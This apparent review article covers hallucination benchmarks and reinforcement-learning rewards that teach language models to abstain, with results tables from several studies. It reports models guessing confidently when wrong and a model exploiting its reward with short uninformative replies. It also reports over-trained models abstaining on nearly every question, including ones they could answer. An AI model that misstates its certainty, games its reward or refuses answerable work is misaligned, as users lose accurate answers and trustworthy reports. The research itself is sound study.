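On 100 questions like these, Claude Fable 5.2 would give about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while Gemini 4 Carbon would give at most 66 right answers and one to four wrong ones. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer Claude Fable 5.2, but someone who can't might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

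If Claude Fable 5.2 avoided guessing as reliably as Gemini 4 Carbon does, without losing any right answers, its net score would rise from 67 to about 78. It would probably lose some right answers, as all four models did when Kalai and colleagues added their check. But the calculation shows that even the leading model could gain from abstaining more.

### Whether penalties change the ranking

Penalties changed the ranking in the first results of *AA-Omniscience*. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, but Claude 4.1 Opus, which was 3 points less accurate, had the best net score because it made fewer errors. The ranking also differed from rankings of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis' overall index at the time but poorly on this test, while Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, beat newer and generally stronger models such as Kimi K2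 Thinking. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

Claude 4.1 Opus soon lost the lead to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes that score mainly to the model being 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The penalty of 1 for each wrong answer was too small to outweigh Gemini 3 Pro's advantage in knowledge.

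A larger penalty would change the current order. At 3 points per error, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 36, or 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it with an accuracy above 49%. At 9 points per error, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would be ahead even with an accuracy of 6%.

These calculations assume that the models would give the same replies. If the prompt stated a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain much more often, as the models in the *Nature* experiment did. Artificial Analysis doesn't vary the penalty, so its results can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 can't identify its doubtful answers or gives them anyway because guessing is worthwhile. An open rubric with several penalties would help distinguish these explanations.

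Artificial Analysis's paper on *AA-Omniscience* suggests a smaller penalty of half a point per error, because with a 1-point penalty, a model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores 0, the same as one that refuses every question. With a half-point penalty, the first model would score 25. This concern was reasonable when most models scored below zero, but it applies less now that the leading score is 67.

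### Longer conversations and web search

Short questions without web access make errors easy to count, but many people use chatbots differently. *HalluHard* (2026) covers 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so an early mistake can carry over into later replies. An automatic judge looks up the sources cited in the replies and checks the replies against the full text, including PDFs.

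Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search. Both models are about a year old, and the benchmark is hard by design, so current models may do better. But web search only halved Claude Opus 4.5's rate, which supports the argument that web access reduces the need to abstain but doesn't remove it.

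The models mostly abstained when asked about something entirely made up. They did worse on obscure but real subjects, which they had probably seen a little about in training. *HalluHard* finds that they filled in the details they were missing about these subjects with plausible ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name could suppress the "can't answer" signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A test that uses only invented people and concepts may therefore make a model look better at abstaining than it is.

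For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions of public interest to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff rated the answers by hand on accuracy, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency. Transparency included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and admitted its limitations.

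Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about some of the sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent over time.

Checking whether a chatbot's answers agree would catch only some of these errors. Comparing several answers can expose an error if the chatbot gives the right figure on Monday and a wrong one on Sunday, but not if it gives the same outdated figure every day. Where rules differ within the UK, the chatbot doesn't need to abstain. It knows something useful and only has to add where it applies, which a score with just three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) can't reward properly. Full Fact's test had only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error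 chatbots make than of how often they make them.

### Have developers responded?

Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, and two Gemini 4 models had rates of 4% a year later. The change of question set can't plausibly explain a drop that large. At xAI, the rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for one version of Grok 4.20 and 17% for a later version, the lowest on the test in April 2026. The company may have reduced the rate further between updates to Grok 4.20.

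The hallucination rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models rose instead. OpenAI's went from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, even though staff at the company had argued in the meantime that developers should stop rewarding guesses. Anthropic's went from about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies' newer models still made fewer errors, because they answered more questions correctly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead on the net score to its low hallucination rate. A year later, Anthropic leads again, but this time because of its accuracy.

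Given the timing, benchmarks could have influenced some of these changes. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the accuracy-only tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey, from version 4.0 of its overall index and added *AA-Omniscience*, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. This gave companies that wanted a high place on the index a reason to reduce wrong answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also includes *AA-Omniscience* among its factuality benchmarks, although the previous year's edition had said that hallucination benchmarks struggled to gain traction.

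None of this shows that the penalty caused the change. Google and xAI may have wanted fewer errors for their customers' sake, and their results don't show how either company reduced them. OpenAI and Anthropic could see the same leaderboard, yet their leading models kept guessing. Anthropic's decision to publish its own net score is the most direct sign that a developer has adopted the idea.

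## What happens when training rewards abstention

Using a penalty for wrong answers as a training reward changes the model itself, while using it on a test changes only how models rank. Since 2025, researchers have trained open models, most of them small, with many such rewards. Most of the rewards reduced wrong answers, but some also reduced right answers far more than others did.

### Supervised training on "I don't know"

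An older method teaches a model to abstain without using rewards. A developer finds questions the model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the result. Zhang, Diao and colleagues published a well-known version, R-Tuning, in 2024. Gekhman and colleagues relabeled unknown facts in the same way, which removed most of a model's errors but modestly reduced its accuracy.

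Training a model to abstain can make it stop answering questions it could answer before. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. The training questions were factual, but the researchers also tested the trained model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before the training, the model solved 83% of these problems. Afterwards it abstained on 91% and solved 2%.

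Imitation training gives a model no feedback when it abstains on a question it could have answered. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback because it scores the model's own replies as they change during training.

### Placing abstention between right and wrong

*TruthRL* gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. It trains the model with GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more likely on questions where wrong answers outnumber right ones, because the average is below zero, and less likely where right answers outnumber wrong ones.

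The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. When the model had to answer from memory, the average results were:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised training on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
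| Reinforcement learning, abstention in between | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained about as often as the one trained with R-Tuning, but its rate of right answers was 11 percentage points higher and its rate of wrong answers was 13 points lower. A much larger share of its abstentions were on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version whose reward only distinguished right from wrong answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

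Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, this time giving the model retrieved documents. The model abstained on 15% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24% with 0, and 34% with 0.5. They prefer 0 because it gave the best score, calculated as right answers minus wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

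Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied this reward over a similar range on questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering pays above a confidence of (1 + *r*)/2. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order:

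| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large for that. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining as the threshold passed its overall accuracy, and Granite nearly did this. Qwen changed more gradually, which suggests it was better at distinguishing them.

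### When abstention takes over or never starts

Raising the penalty for errors also makes a model abstain more. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B with error penalties from 0 to 20. They used logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 10, it got a few percent wrong at most and abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

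At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell back to about 10%. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, probably because answering at that penalty is worthwhile only above 95% confidence, which a model still learning the task rarely reaches. Once the model always abstains, it produces no answers that could earn a reward, so training can't steer it back to answering when that becomes worthwhile.

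Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar tipping point when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. When the penalty for a wrong answer was below a little over 2 points, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its chance of success was too low for answering to raise its expected score. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The tipping point is close to 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, the penalty at which a model that is right 70% of the time gains nothing on average by answering everything. The model seems to have adjusted its general willingness to answer more than its decision on each problem. Just above the tipping point, it was more selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had often failed and 1% of the others.

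The opposite failure occurs if the model never says "I don't know" during training, since reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces. On competition math, Jha and colleagues found that Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training. With eight replies per problem, only about one set of replies in 400 would include an abstention. Training raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model abstained on none of the problems.

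The penalty may have no effect if every reply in a group is an answer rather than an abstention. On the reward scale in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a higher confidence threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount, so comparing each reward with the group's average cancels the change. The paper's reinforcement learning experiments were inconclusive, and their results varied across three runs with different random seeds.

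One remedy is to teach the model to abstain through supervised training before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues did this by changing a random 30% of the answers to "I don't know". On competition math, Granite then got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halved the original model's errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. But reinforcement learning without this preparation had produced 66% right and 34% wrong. The prepared model therefore had 31 points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer errors, which is worthwhile only if an error is penalized almost four times as heavily as a right answer is rewarded.

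### Paying an abstention as much as a right answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used one language model to compare another's replies with documents found on the web. The reward is 0 if any part of the reply contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer, which would seem to encourage the model to abstain on everything.

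The training objective also includes a cost for moving away from the original model. The model maximizes its average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much its probabilities have changed. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

(old probability) · e^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the reward. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their larger model, so a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's weight by e^1000. Wrong answers practically disappear, while right answers and abstentions keep their old proportions to each other.

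Suppose the original model answers a familiar question correctly 80% of the time and wrongly 15% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the other responses in the same proportion, the new model is right 94% of the time and abstains 6%. On an unfamiliar question, the original model might be right 1% of the time, be wrong 94% and abstain 5%. The new model is then right 17% of the time and abstains 83%. Always abstaining would earn the same reward but require a larger change from the original model. The original model must already abstain sometimes, because removing wrong answers only rescales the probabilities of the responses that remain.

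Actual training only approximates this ideal. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 let the model collect rewards with short, uninformative replies, which offer fewer chances for error. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability.

They trained Qwen3-8B on requests from real chatbot users and then tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA. The test prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The shares of right answers are calculated from the published rates:

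| Qwen3-8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

When the prompt required an answer, the trained model's accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training, so learning to abstain had not made it less able to answer. Comparing these figures with the results in the table suggests that about one in 20 of its abstentions on PopQA, and one in six on GPQA, replaced an answer that would have been right. Even after training, most of the answers it attempted on PopQA were wrong.

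### Rewarding an honest confidence level

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, so that a user or a program can discard doubtful answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. Under this combined score, a model that has a chance *p* of being right and reports it honestly earns *p*² on average.

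A model that reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time earns 0.81 on average, and one that reports 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time earns 0.09. If the second model reports 90% confidence instead, its average drops to −0.27. Being right more often and reporting confidence accurately therefore both raise the average reward.

The logarithmic rule doesn't have this advantage. When it is combined with a point for correctness, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. In a small experiment on guessing the next draw from five options, a model trained this way almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. But on ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not fall into this pattern, and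 it got only slightly fewer answers right.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then a confidence level. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

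| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier loss | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyze its doubts reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points without analysis.

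But good calibration doesn't guarantee good abstention, which requires separating right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer on HotpotQA, the model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unfamiliar subjects, it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining. It matched the Brier version's accuracy, but its calibration error was 31 points. They tested it with a prompt that forbade abstaining, which favors the method trained to state confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on math problems, scoring each on right answers minus penalized errors. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their models trained to abstain did better than a model trained to state its confidence,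 especially when the penalty was high. Each method does well on the measure closest to its own reward, so the choice depends on whether the user needs a probability or a decision about whether to answer.

### Training one model for many thresholds

On an open-rubric test, an ideal model would adjust its caution to the penalty stated in each question. Prompting alone may not achieve this. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models still typically abstained on less than 1% of math, medical and science questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues saw a stronger response on SimpleQA, so the effect of a stated penalty seems to depend on the models and the subject.

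Training on stated penalties has worked surprisingly badly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a study led by ByteDance researchers, drew a random confidence threshold for each training problem and stated it in the prompt. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

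Mohamadi and colleagues got a slightly better result with Qwen3.5-4B on competition math. They stated a random penalty for wrong answers, between 0 and 10, in each prompt, and the model abstained more when the penalty was higher. But its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall. The model trained on varying penalties seems to have learned to partly ignore the changes and abstain at a compromise rate.

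The ByteDance team then had the model state a confidence level, rewarded it with Damani and colleagues' formula, and applied the threshold afterwards. On 100 very hard math problems, this model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for one trained on right or wrong alone. A cut-off at 50% confidence correctly showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time with the new reward and 39% without it. A single model can therefore serve users with different thresholds, as long as another program applies the threshold.

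### How many right answers the rewards cost

When rewarding abstention reduces errors, it usually reduces right answers too. The loss is worthwhile if the penalty per error is greater than the number of right answers lost divided by the number of errors avoided. The figures below are in percentage points and were calculated from the published results. The models of Wei, Yang and colleagues and those of Mohamadi and colleagues are compared with the same models trained without credit for abstaining. The other models are compared with their own results before training.

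| Reward and test | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, PopQA | 2.4 | 44.4 | 0.05 points |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues, four sets of factual questions | 5.7 | 42.8 | 0.13 points |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty 1, competition math | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 points |
| Chen and colleagues, GPQA | 4.6 | 21.7 | 0.2 points |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen, 0.3 for abstaining, medical exams | 17 | 17 | 1 point |
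| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty 10, competition math | 26 | 8.7 | 3 points |

The models and questions differ too much to rank the methods. A model has more errors to avoid on PopQA, where it was wrong 71% of the time, than on math problems, where it was wrong 11% of the time. But the two math results come from the same model, so they show how the loss of right answers grows with the penalty. A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points and accuracy by about 25 more. The larger penalty is still worthwhile when an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but few everyday questions are like that.

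Some of the answers lost to abstention can be recovered. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model the same logic puzzle again each time it abstained, up to 64 attempts in total, the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. So the model could solve most of the puzzles it had abstained on by trying another line of reasoning. Wrong answers rose too, but by much less. The researchers also passed each puzzle from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one answered. This method got 88.1% of the puzzles right with 2.2 queries on average, but the last model in the chain, which had not been trained to abstain, brought back many of the errors.

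The quality of the grader also affects over-abstention. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced their usual language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Simple rules can reject right answers that are worded differently from the reference, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

### New subjects, long answers and agents

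Learned abstention carries over to new subjects to some extent. The model that Wei, Yang and colleagues trained on factual questions solved 84.6% of the GSM8K math problems, slightly more than before that training, and abstained on only 2.7%. A model trained with R-Tuning had abstained on most of the problems in the same test.

The ByteDance team tested transfer in the other direction, from math to SimpleQA. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the share of right decisions about whether to answer or withhold rose from 14% to 54%. The researchers conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge, and the improvement supports that conclusion. But the model knew only about 6% of the answers, so withholding everything would have been right 94% of the time. With the 50% cut-off, users would still have seen wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

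Narrow training can also cause odd side effects. Damani and colleagues trained one model on math after a short round of supervised training, and its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

For long answers, a model can leave out doubtful claims instead of declining the whole request. After training with Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while false ones fell from about 21 to 5. A reward based on the share of claims that the evidence supported also reduced errors, but the model learned to add true statements that were irrelevant or trivial, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7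 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, that score stayed at about 54.

The ByteDance team instead had the model give a confidence level for each step of a math solution, so that a user could see which steps were doubtful. Only the final answer could be checked during training, so the team combined the levels into one number, at first by multiplying them. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which looks suitably low for a wrong solution even though every step is overconfident. Using the lowest level instead forces the model to identify a weak step, and it separated right steps from wrong ones better.

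For agents that search the web, the right moment to give up also depends on what a search could still find. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for such agents that varies by question. The method estimates how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets each question right, and gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions that version usually gets wrong. During training, the reward for abstaining falls if the agent abstains too often and rises if it abstains too rarely. This addresses the collapse seen with fixed rewards, but the estimates come from an earlier version of the agent and can become outdated. Wei, Yang and colleagues blamed outdated estimates of this kind when an extra reward for abstaining on "unknown" questions failed to improve their three-valued reward.

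### Use in released models

*TruthRL* has several co-authors at Meta, and ByteDance staff led the work on many thresholds. Both groups published results for open models they had trained as experiments, which doesn't show that either company uses these rewards in its products. Meta also chose Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples with care, but selecting training data is different from rewarding abstention.

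The behavior of released models doesn't settle the question either. GPT-5-thinking-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon abstain often, but a three-valued reward, a confidence reward or supervised examples could each have caused this.
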